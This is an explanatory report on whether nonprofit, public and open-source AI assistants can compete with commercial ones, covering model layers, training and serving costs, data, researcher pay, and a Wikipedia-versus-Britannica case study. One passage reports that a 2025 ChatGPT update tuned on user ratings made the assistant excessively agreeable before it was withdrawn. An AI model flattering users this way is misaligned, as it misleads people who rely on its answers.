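# Can nonprofit, public and open-source AI assistants compete with commercial ones?

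## What a general assistant is made of and what competing would mean

A general assistant is a computer service that answers questions and carries out many kinds of tasks in ordinary language. People use assistants to draft letters, translate forms, make sense of a lab result or write a program. Companies build and run the best-known ones: ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic), Meta AI, and Grok (xAI). Several others are non-commercial, meaning that a nonprofit, a public body or a group of volunteers runs them for purposes other than making a profit for owners. Whether these can compete depends partly on money and partly on the parts an assistant needs, since hardly anyone outside the largest companies supplies all of them.

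A new assistant entering the market in late 2026 would face very large rivals. At a briefing on December 2, OpenAI said ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans, so roughly eleven in twelve users pay nothing (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, announced in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who use a service only once in a month and each company counts in its own way. Using one method for all three services, the research firm Sensor Tower estimated in May that ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662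 million and Claude 245 million, at a time when Google was announcing 900 million for Gemini. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares these estimates with the companies' own figures. Advertising now helps cover the cost of serving users who don't pay. OpenAI began showing ads in the United States in February 2026 and announced in August that it would extend them to 31 European countries, in both cases only on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*, 2026).

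### The layers of an assistant

A general assistant is built on a pretrained model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Pretraining uses an enormous collection of text. At each step, the training program looks up the token that really came next, computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens the average penalty falls, and it cannot fall very far unless the weights come to encode grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Pretraining is the largest training stage, and the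 leading companies run it on many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months.

Pretraining produces a text predictor. Given a question, it may continue with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers write model conversations and train the system to imitate them. Human raters or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and programming, where software can check a result, the model produces many attempts and training reinforces the ones that worked. Post-training also shapes the assistant's tone, its refusals and its ability to use tools. A modest version costs far less than pretraining, so a group that can't afford to pretrain a large model can post-train someone else's.

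Once a model is trained, somebody has to run it to answer users, which is called inference. The weights sit in the memory of chips in a data center, and every token of every answer requires another pass through them. An assistant that gets a million different questions has to calculate a million answers, whereas a website can store a page once and send it to a million readers for very little money. The assistant also needs enough machines for the busiest hour of the day. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it carries ads because keeping the free and Go plans fast and reliable takes "significant infrastructure and ongoing investment".

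Most of what users see is part of the product around the model, including web search, file reading, memory of earlier conversations, phone apps, and connections to email and calendars. The model cannot open a web page, so it writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads before it answers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, describes an assistant that works across a person's apps without waiting for questions. In one example, it finds that a television bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner approves. A rival with an equally good model could still lack anything like this. Building it is mostly ordinary software work, but there is a lot to do, and the work is continuous because the connected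 apps keep changing.

The last component is the channel through which people reach the assistant. Meta AI took 20 months to reach a billion monthly users and Gemini about 41, by the companies' own counts. The News in Data notes that both were built into products people already had, such as WhatsApp, Instagram and Android phones. ChatGPT, which had no such head start, took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. A good channel does not guarantee success, since Grok has the social network X behind it and had 117 million monthly users in March 2026. Claude had no mass-market platform of its own, but its mobile app grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later, according to estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb. So a latecomer without a platform can still grow quickly, at least when it has one of the strongest models and a company's money behind it,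 both of which nonprofits and universities generally lack.

### Open-weight and fully open models

The layers can come from different suppliers because some developers publish their models. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on suitable hardware, but the developer can keep the training data and code secret. For example, a hospital or a hobbyist can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, alter it and build a service on it, but OpenAI has not published the text it was trained on. The developer of a fully open model, such as Olmo from the Seattle research nonprofit Ai2, also publishes the training data, code and training records.

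For someone who just wants to run an assistant, a fully open model and one released only as weights offer much the same thing. Conversations can stay on the operator's own machines, and the original developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. A fully open model is more useful to people who want to check it or make the next one. Outsiders can search Olmo's training data for copyrighted books, private information or test questions that would inflate its scores, and with enough computing power they can repeat the training with changes. Users of gpt-oss-120b can do neither, and when it grows outdated they must wait for OpenAI or another company to give away a newer one. However, a fully open model may well be weaker than one whose makers published only the weights.

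### Who trained it, who runs it, who pays, who decides

Because the layers can have different owners, "non-commercial" is a matter of degree. For any assistant, it helps to ask who trained the model, who runs the service, who pays, and who decides when the rules change or somebody offers to buy the whole thing. Whoever trained the model chose the data, the languages and much of the behavior. The operator handles every conversation. Funders can leave, and they usually want something for their money.

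ChatGPT looks commercial in nearly every respect. OpenAI trains the model and runs the service, with money from subscribers, advertisers and investors. OpenAI's managers make the decisions, under a board that a nonprofit foundation has appointed since the company reorganized in 2025. Apertus looks very different. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing center trained it with public money and decide what happens to it. When it was released in 2025, a small nonprofit project called Public AI offered it to the public on computing capacity donated by partners.

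Many arrangements mix commercial and non-commercial parts. If a foundation rents servers from Amazon and runs a model that a company has given away, its assistant is non-commercial by the usual definition, which only considers who runs the service. Yet companies supplied the two most expensive layers and could decline to supply the next version. Conversely, a government that buys subscriptions for its citizens pays for the service and can write conditions into the contract, but a company does everything else.

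### Equal, good enough, or popular

"Competitive" is also ambiguous. On the strictest reading, a non-commercial assistant has to equal the best, which means running a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. The usual measure is the capability gap, which is how many months earlier the best closed models reached another model's current level. How much a gap matters depends on the work. A programmer who hands over a full day's task will immediately notice a gap of a year, but someone who wants an email shortened probably won't.

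For most people, the relevant test is whether an assistant is good enough for everyday requests, so a public assistant has to match what companies offer for free. Those free offerings have moved further from the frontier. Since October 9, 2026, personal accounts without a subscription have had access only to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three Gemini models, according to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*. Four days later, Google released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and offered it to consumers only on its two higher paid plans, according to Rijo. A public assistant that matched Flash-Lite would therefore give non-paying Gemini users as good a model as they have today, though still one well behind the best. The standard for everyday use also rises. If people come to expect an assistant that chases refunds unprompted, one that only answers questions will start to feel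 inadequate, even if its answers are good.

Popularity is only loosely related to quality. Meta AI reached its billion users in the spring of 2025, when Meta's models trailed those of OpenAI and Google. Claude's models rank among the strongest, yet Sensor Tower's May estimate gave it less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users is 12 million people, more than the population of Switzerland, so a non-commercial service could be a great success by the standards of most public institutions and still have a negligible share of the market.

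The answer can differ for each meaning of "compete." A national assistant for a small language could handle nearly everything its speakers ask, yet be a year behind the most capable models and lose most of those speakers to the app already on their phones. Whether that counts as failure depends on why somebody wanted the assistant.

### Why people want one, and why others doubt it

One common reason for wanting a noncommercial assistant is accountability. When Google took two of its three models away from free accounts, it gave no explanation in its help pages, as Rijo observes, and users had nobody to appeal to. A public body would at least have to answer to voters or a parliament. Another reason is language. Companies have most reason to invest where the paying customers are, so speakers of smaller languages get only the incidental benefits of that investment. Governments also worry about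 depending on a foreign company's assistant, which schools and ministries can lose through a price rise, a sanctions order or a change of product policy.

Privacy and advertising have become hard to separate. During its ad test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. OpenAI states that advertisers see only aggregate figures, that ads never influence answers, and that no ads appear near topics such as health or politics. Those are real limits if they hold, but outsiders have no good way to check the claim about answers because both the model and the ad system are closed. The company also keeps looking for more ad space. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports an October test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is still working on a reply.

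Still, freedom from advertising may attract fewer people than its advocates hope. OpenAI wrote in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. The company was judging its own product, though ChatGPT's continued growth fits the claim. People who dislike ads can also avoid them without leaving commercial assistants, by paying for a higher plan or by staying on ChatGPT's free plan and accepting fewer messages a day. Anthropic said early in 2026 that Claude would carry no ads, according to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*.

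The most awkward objection to non-commercial assistants is that commercial ones are already free, so no rival can undercut them on price. Free plans now carry ads and have lost some models, which weakens the objection somewhat, but they remain hard to beat for a quick question. Non-commercial projects may also struggle to keep pace. Google announced its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fifteen days after releasing Argon, and few public tenders close that quickly. Low use makes other problems worse, because a service with few users gets little feedback for improving its answers and has trouble defending its budget. It also needs a large budget to compete. Alphabet spent $7.7 billion on shared AI research in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and no nonprofit or university laboratory works with sums of that order.

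## What it costs to train, run and improve a leading assistant

Alphabet spent $7.7 billion on research in a single quarter, but that money paid for several different things, and a non-commercial project does not have to buy them all. The costs of an assistant are the training run that produces the model, the experiments that come before it, the machines that answer users, the data, and the staff. A project that trains its own model has to cover all five, while one that starts from somebody else's open-weight model avoids most of the first two.

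### The final training run

A simple rule gives the approximate amount of compute that pretraining takes:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For every token, the computer performs two operations per parameter: it multiplies the parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models the rule includes only the parameters used.

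The Chinese company DeepSeek published the figures needed to apply the rule to its V3 model, released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion and by 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of compute by dividing the total number of operations by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. The kind of chip that DeepSeek used can theoretically perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the paper assumes that pretraining reaches 15 to 35 percent of the theoretical speed. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for V3, which implies that its chips ran at about 33 percent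 of their theoretical speed. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, the run cost $5.576 million.

Frontier runs are far larger. The largest known one produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 150 times as much as V3. It also estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year and their training cost 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Costs grow more slowly than compute because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. If the cost of the largest run had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would now be close to $3 billion.

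That figure is only an extrapolation, since the leading companies rarely disclose what a run costs, and they do not always make the next run bigger. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks market pressure to release quickly was probably part of the reason. A bigger run also may not produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was trained on more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A public laboratory that managed to raise half a billion dollars for one enormous run could still end up well behind the leading companies.

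### The experiments behind the run

DeepSeek's $5.6 million became famous in early 2025 as the cost of a model that rivaled America's best. The figure is plausible, but it excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek states in its report. Before a final run, developers test designs and data mixtures on small models, generate artificial training text, and train models that they never release. An error in a run that occupies thousands of chips for months is very expensive, so they try to find errors in small runs first. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Transformer, describes the experiments as a way to be sure "you've algorithmically got the right thing" before committing to a large run.

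OpenAI spent far more on experiments than on the final training runs of the models it released. Denain and Wu's institute estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to those final runs. That estimate covered one company in one year, but Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both companies published their research compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with their own estimates of what the released models cost.

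| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million, and without that family of models the share drops to about 12 percent. Still, the final run is a minority of the spending in all three cases. DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers a single run, while OpenAI's $5 billion covers a year of research, so the two figures don't show that DeepSeek was 900 times as efficient. If DeepSeek's ratio of experiments to final run matched Z.ai's, V3 would have needed about $45 million of research compute in all, still far less than OpenAI spent.

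Companies behind the frontier should be able to skip some of the experiments. They can read what others publish, pick up rumors, or learn that something is possible. They can also train on the answers of a stronger model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If imitation lets these companies skip many experiments, they should put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. MiniMax's share fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

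For a nonprofit, the amounts spent probably matter more than the shares. Both Chinese companies were behind the leaders and could learn from them, yet each spent well over $100 million in a year on research compute, excluding researchers' pay. That is a reasonable guess at the minimum for an organization that wants to keep training its own models at a moderate distance behind the frontier. Time on a public supercomputer can replace some of that spending, but the organization would still need to run the experiments.

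The leading companies now spend far more than these figures. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the third quarter alone, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

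OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including $19 billion on research and development, according to audited accounts obtained by the Financial Times and relayed in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Nearly $6 billion went on sales and marketing, more than the company spent on research compute in 2024. Few nonprofits have comparable advertising budgets, which puts them at a disadvantage even when their product is good.

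Customers now cover almost all of Anthropic's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in $17 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If enough users pay, a company's revenue grows as it gains users, and it can fund more research. Each new user of a free public assistant with no advertising only adds to its costs, so governments or donors have to agree to increase its budget as more people use it.

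### Answering users

The cost of running an assistant depends mostly on what people ask it to do. A public assistant with ten million daily users, each getting five answers a day of 500 tokens (about 375 words), would produce 25 billion tokens a day. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $25,000 a day. The annual cost would be about $9 million, which is less than a dollar per user and less than many cities spend on their libraries.

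Suppose the same people each give five tasks a day to an agent, which looks things up, writes and runs programs, and checks its own work. If each task takes 50,000 tokens, the service processes a hundred times as many tokens, and the yearly bill rises to about $900 million. Few public bodies could afford that for an assistant. They could instead offer chat to everyone and limit use of the agent, much as commercial free plans do.

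Actual prices can be higher or lower than the $1 used as an illustration. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million output tokens for V3.2, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, charged $2.50 for Kimi K2. Both models were among the strongest open-weight models at the time, though stronger ones have appeared since.

| Price per million tokens | Five short answers a day, yearly cost | Five agent tasks a day, yearly cost |
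|---|---|---|
| $0.42 (DeepSeek V3.2) | $3.8 million | $380 million |
| $1.00 (illustrative) | $9.1 million | $910 million |
| $2.50 (Kimi K2) | $23 million | $2.3 billion |

A rough calculation from the hardware suggests that the lowest price is possible. Running a model takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the parameters don't have to be updated. With 37 billion active parameters, 25 billion tokens a day require an average of 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. For training that consists largely of generating text, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their theoretical speed. At 10 percent, the service needs about 215 chips, which cost $3.8 million a year at $2 an hour each. The match with DeepSeek's price is partly luck, since assuming 5 or 20 percent would be equally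 reasonable and would double or halve the result.

These sums leave out much of the cost, starting with the text that the model reads. Providers charge separately for input and output tokens, as PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains. The input includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any web pages the assistant has looked up, so it is often much longer than the answer. With 5,000 input tokens for every answer, at the $0.28 per million that DeepSeek charged for input, the ten million users would cost another $26 million a year, nearly seven times as much as the answers. Agents read even more, because they reread the record of their work at every step. Providers give large discounts on text that the model has just processed, which reduces the cost of input considerably.

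Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and the operator pays for those tokens even if the user never sees them. A 500-token reply to a hard question can easily need several thousand tokens of reasoning. The operator could turn reasoning off for simple requests, but software would have to identify those requests and would sometimes get it wrong.

An operator that rents whole machines pays for them even when they are idle. A national assistant has most of its users in one or two time zones, so it is busy in the evening and nearly empty at four in the morning. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, the operator needs about 650 chips instead of 215. Buying tokens from a provider with customers around the world avoids paying for this idle capacity, but it means sending conversations to an outside company. Staff are another expense not included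 in the token price, and for a modest chat service they may well cost more than computing. A hundred employees at $200,000 each cost $20 million a year, more than twice the $9 million for short answers.

Today's token prices may also be too low to last. PitchBook's investment analysts argue that the lowest prices don't cover the cost of serving the models and that private lenders are funding the difference. They are judging other companies' costs, so this is far from certain. But OpenAI's accounts suggest that serving users is expensive even at the prices it charges. The Decoder reports that internal documents obtained by The Information show an adjusted gross margin of 33 percent, against a target of 46 percent. Delivering the service therefore used about two thirds of revenue, before any spending on research or marketing.

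An assistant that answers short questions for ten million people doesn't need its own data center. It would use a tiny fraction of a typical one-gigawatt site, which costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. Renting is also feasible in principle, because the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI estimates. However, the compute available to rent largely belongs to the same few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

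Small organizations also pay more to rent compute. Anthropic says in its filing, as Nolan reports, that compute bought under short commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, and it attributes most of its operating loss to this. It has responded by committing to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. A charity with annual grants or an agency with an annual budget can seldom sign a five-year contract, so it may always have to pay the higher rate.

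Data centers are slow to build as well as expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that most of the ten countries it covers need two to three years to get a data center from approval to running chips. In its financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million in lifetime value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. A public body might accept a lower financial return, but it would still lose a year of useful life from chips that age quickly.

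### Data, and what users teach a service

Developers need training data as well as money for compute, and open projects have a fairly good supply for the first stage of training. Anyone can download FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of filtered English web text that the company Hugging Face released in 2024. DeepSeek used about as many tokens to train V3. Open collections have less text in many smaller languages, because there is less of it on the web, and less from books, recent journalism and scientific articles, because publishers hold the rights.

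Companies can buy access to some of that material. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Companies can also afford large legal settlements. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A settlement a hundredth of that size would close many nonprofits. Some open projects therefore use only text they are clearly allowed to use. In 2025, a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, which contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed material. The collection is large, but it inevitably lacks most of what people have published in the past few decades.

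The shortage is worse in post-training. Companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write model answers and to explain what is wrong with bad ones. They also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a task and a program can grade the result. An environment might imitate an online shop and check whether the model canceled the right order. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Open collections of tasks and worked answers exist, and some are good, but commercial models generated a large share of the answers. An open project that trains on those answers is partly learning from the products it hopes to replace, which the companies' terms of use often forbid.

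Operators also use records of use to improve their assistants. When someone presses the thumbs-down button, asks for the answer again or gives up halfway, the operator learns that something went wrong. It can turn these signals into training examples or use them to compare two versions of a model on live traffic. A better model attracts more users, who supply more signals. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, said it retrains its autocomplete model several times a day using data on which suggestions programmers accept. The new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28 percent more often. Cursor was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so it could measure even small improvements within hours.

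How much this helps a general assistant is less clear. Code suggestions have a clear test of success, whereas people often like an answer because it flatters them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that gave more weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew it within days. Claude's rise with far fewer users than ChatGPT also suggests that feedback from a huge audience isn't essential. A large audience probably matters more for improving the product than the model, because operators need to know which features people use and where they get stuck.

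Collecting conversations is harder for a non-commercial service because many of its supporters want it so that nobody keeps what they say. It can ask users for permission, but it needs users first. To build a public record of real conversations, researchers at Ai2 and several universities offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share the logs. The resulting collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations. At the earlier example's rate of five answers per user a day, ten million users would produce 50 million exchanges daily.

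### Researchers and their pay

Leading companies can pay researchers far more than universities and nonprofits do. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had agreed to give one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. That would pay about 300 people $200,000 a year for the same period. It was an extreme case from a hiring contest that lasted a few months, but ordinary pay is also high. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock compensation at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Computer science professors at American universities typically earn $100,000 to $250,000 a year, and nonprofits mostly pay senior researchers in the low hundreds of thousands.

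Commercial AI companies can afford to pay researchers so much because they have few employees for their size. Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, according to Epoch AI. If a company spends $10 billion a quarter on chips, a researcher who makes training one percent more efficient is worth $100 million a quarter. The same improvement saves only $500,000 a year at a laboratory that spends $50 million a year on compute. A nonprofit has less money, and the same researcher is also worth less to it financially, so it would be foolish to match the commercial offer.

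Some researchers accept lower pay because they can publish, choose their own problems or live near their families, and universities have long relied on this. But researchers are also drawn to jobs with access to large amounts of compute, and companies offer more of that too. Even Ai2, one of the best-funded nonprofit laboratories, has lost senior people to companies. A project that only adapts and runs existing models mainly needs good software engineers, designers and people who know the language and institutions of its users. They are easier to hire on a public salary than someone who has led a frontier training run.

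### Whether falling prices are enough

Some researchers think these large numbers are misleading. Hugging Face's *Compute and Competition in AI* (2026), which introduces a study of training costs by Luccioni and colleagues, argues that public debate treats the most expensive models as typical. The study looked at models that are notable for reasons other than cost, such as efficiency, openness or scientific value. Training them cost from a few thousand dollars to a few tens of millions, and organizations sometimes shared the expense. The article compares frontier models to Formula 1 cars, which people don't need for buying groceries, and advises people to start with the task and find the cheapest model that does it well.

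This is clearly good advice for a hospital that wants to read scanned forms, but it is less helpful for a general assistant, which has to deal with whatever people type, from a tax question to a broken spreadsheet. Much of the evidence concerns narrow uses such as text recognition and genome sequencing, where a small model can match a giant one. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in promoting open models, because hosting them is its business. But some models in the study come close to the largest ones across general tests and cost tens of millions to train, and these are the relevant cases for a public assistant. Their training costs need the same correction as DeepSeek's, since experiments and failed attempts could multiply the bill several times. Even so, a medium-sized country could afford the total.

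The stronger argument for modest budgets is that a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Prices fall because smaller models become able to do what only large ones could, chips improve, and providers compete. Even at the slowest rate, the $900 million agent service in the example would cost $100 million after one year and about $11 million after two. Hardware requirements also fall. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, according to Epoch AI.

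The cost of training has fallen similarly. GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by late 2025, the largest data center could have trained more than twenty models of that scale every month. An organization could now have an assistant as good as the first GPT-4 for very little money, but hardly anyone would be content with it because free commercial services are much better.

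Total spending has still risen because usage is growing faster than the price of compute is falling, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes. Some of that growth comes from new users, and some from people asking for more. Longer reasoning and agents make assistants more useful but also use many more tokens per request, so a service's total bill can rise even if it pays less per token every year. Price declines measured on fixed tests miss this increase because the tests stay the same while users' requests become more demanding.

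The cost of a public assistant depends largely on how big a lag behind the frontier its users will tolerate. A city or a large foundation can already afford to provide short answers from a good open-weight model, and so, certainly, can a national government such as South Korea's, which is funding an assistant for all its residents. Agents at the current standard are not affordable unless the operator strictly limits them. If prices keep falling, even at the slow end of the measured range, an operator that stays two years behind could offer today's agents for about what a busy chat service costs now. But users would have to prefer those agents to whatever companies offer for free by then.

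## Wikipedia: how volunteers displaced commercial encyclopedias

Wikipedia is the usual example of a non-commercial service that people chose over commercial ones. Volunteers write it, a charity runs it, and eight years after its launch it had almost the entire audience for online encyclopedias. Its main competitors were Encyclopædia Britannica, which dated from 1768, and Encarta, which Microsoft had sold on CD-ROM since 1993. Whether a public assistant could repeat this depends on which of the conditions that helped Wikipedia also apply to AI.

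### From expert review to open editing

Wikipedia's founders started with a much stricter project. In March 2000 the internet entrepreneur Jimmy Wales launched Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia. His company, Bomis, paid for it, and Larry Sanger was its editor-in-chief. Experts wrote the articles as volunteers, and each article went through seven stages, including two rounds of review and two of copyediting. With few exceptions, the editors had to hold doctorates. Nupedia had 21 articles after its first year.

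In January 2001 Wales and Sanger opened a side project for drafting articles before the review began. It ran on a wiki, a website that any visitor can edit, with changes published at once. Wikipedia gained about 200 articles in its first month and 18,000 in its first year. Nupedia had completed 24 articles when its server crashed in September 2003, and nobody restored it. *Why Wikipedia survives while others haven't* (Skomorokh, 2011) quotes Wales as calling Wikipedia "a child of the dot com crash" and explaining that volunteers got so much control partly because there was no money to hire anyone.

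Cheaper commercial products did much of the damage to Britannica's print business before Wikipedia existed. Its US sales peaked at 120,000 sets in 1990, according to the New York Times article *After 244 Years Encyclopaedia Britannica Stops the Presses* (2012), and had dropped to 40,000 by 1996, according to In-plant Impressions' *End of Era for Encyclopedia's Print Edition*. The Los Angeles Times' *Encyclopaedia Britannica ends print run* describes families buying home computers that came with a CD-ROM encyclopedia instead of a $1,500 leather-bound set. Britannica made its full text free online in 1999 and tried to fund it with advertising, but the advertising market collapsed and it went back to charging in 2001, the year Wikipedia appeared.

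In January 2009 Wikipedia received 97 percent of American visits to online encyclopedias, against 1.27 percent for Encarta and 0.57 percent for Britannica, according to Computerwoche's *Hitwise*. Two months later Microsoft announced it was closing Encarta, because people now "seek and consume information in considerably different ways", as The Register's *Microsoft kills MSN Encarta* (2009) reported. Britannica stopped printing its encyclopedia in 2012, with about 4,000 of its last 12,000 sets still in a warehouse. The company survived, mostly by selling teaching materials.

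### Why contributors came

Openness alone doesn't explain Wikipedia's success, since seven other groups had already tried to build a collaborative English-language encyclopedia online. *Almost Wikipedia* (Benjamin Mako Hill, 2013) compares all eight projects, using 11 long interviews with their founders and about 3,000 pages of archival material. Hill proposed three reasons why only Wikipedia attracted contributors in large numbers.

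One explanation for Wikipedia's success is that the product was familiar. Anybody who had used an encyclopedia at school knew roughly what an article should look like, whereas several founders of other projects wanted to work out what a reference work for the web should be. Contributing was also easy, because a visitor could fix one sentence and never come back. Because articles had no bylines and belonged to nobody, people were less shy about changing them and felt less pressure to write something brilliant. By contrast, the Distributed Encyclopedia and GNUpedia expected single authors to maintain their own articles on separate websites, according to *Wikipedia happy accident* (2009).

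Hill also found that most of the other founders were technologists who built a platform and waited for writers. GNUpedia had several people working on its infrastructure and none on its articles. According to Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), which reported on a talk by Hill, Wikipedia was the only one of the eight that didn't build its own technology, and this left Wales and Sanger free to recruit contributors. Engineers who want to build a public assistant could easily make the same mistake as GNUpedia.

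Because Wikipedia was the only success among the eight cases, though, any feature unique to it will look like a cause. Such successes are also very rare. Hill notes in *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production* that the vast majority of peer production projects never attract even a second contributor.

Google's role in Wikipedia's success is harder to determine. Britannica's president, Jorge Cauz, complained in 2009 that Google put Wikipedia at the top of its results. In the comments on Skomorokh's article, one reader called the ranking a marketing subsidy, and another answered that Google ranked Wikipedia highly because so many websites linked to it. Both readers are probably right. Links raised the ranking, the ranking brought readers, and a small fraction of those readers became editors.

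### The test against Britannica

In December 2005 the journal Nature published the best-known comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its news staff sent 50 pairs of science entries to experts, without telling them which encyclopedia each entry came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Four of the errors in each encyclopedia were serious.

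Britannica demanded a retraction. Its response, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), pointed out that a third more errors is hardly "close", the word in Nature's headline. It also objected to the texts Nature had used, some of which came from Britannica's yearbook or student edition. One reviewer complained of omissions after seeing only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids. Another received a text on a chemical reaction, which Nature's staff had pieced together from two articles. Nature also had not checked the reviewers' claims, and it counted the correct spelling "Crotone" as an error.

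Nature (2006) refused to retract the article. It replied that Britannica's website had returned the yearbook and student texts for those topics, that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. It also argued that the reviewers' mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias equally, since the reviewers did not know the source of each text.

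That is a good defense against the charge of unchecked reviewers but a weaker one against the charge about excerpts. If Nature shortened Britannica's entries more often or more heavily than Wikipedia's, it would have inflated the count of Britannica's omissions, even with blind review. Wikipedia was therefore probably somewhat further behind than the totals suggest. But nobody checked the criticisms of Wikipedia as carefully as Britannica's editors checked those of Britannica, so the true gap is unknown. The test also covered only science and didn't score the writing, which several reviewers found confusing in Wikipedia.

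Wikipedia won its audience anyway. By then it had close to four million entries in 200 languages, it was free, and volunteers could update it within minutes of an event. Most readers evidently accepted a few more errors for these advantages, which is encouraging for an assistant that aims to be good enough rather than the best.

### What Wikipedia costs to run

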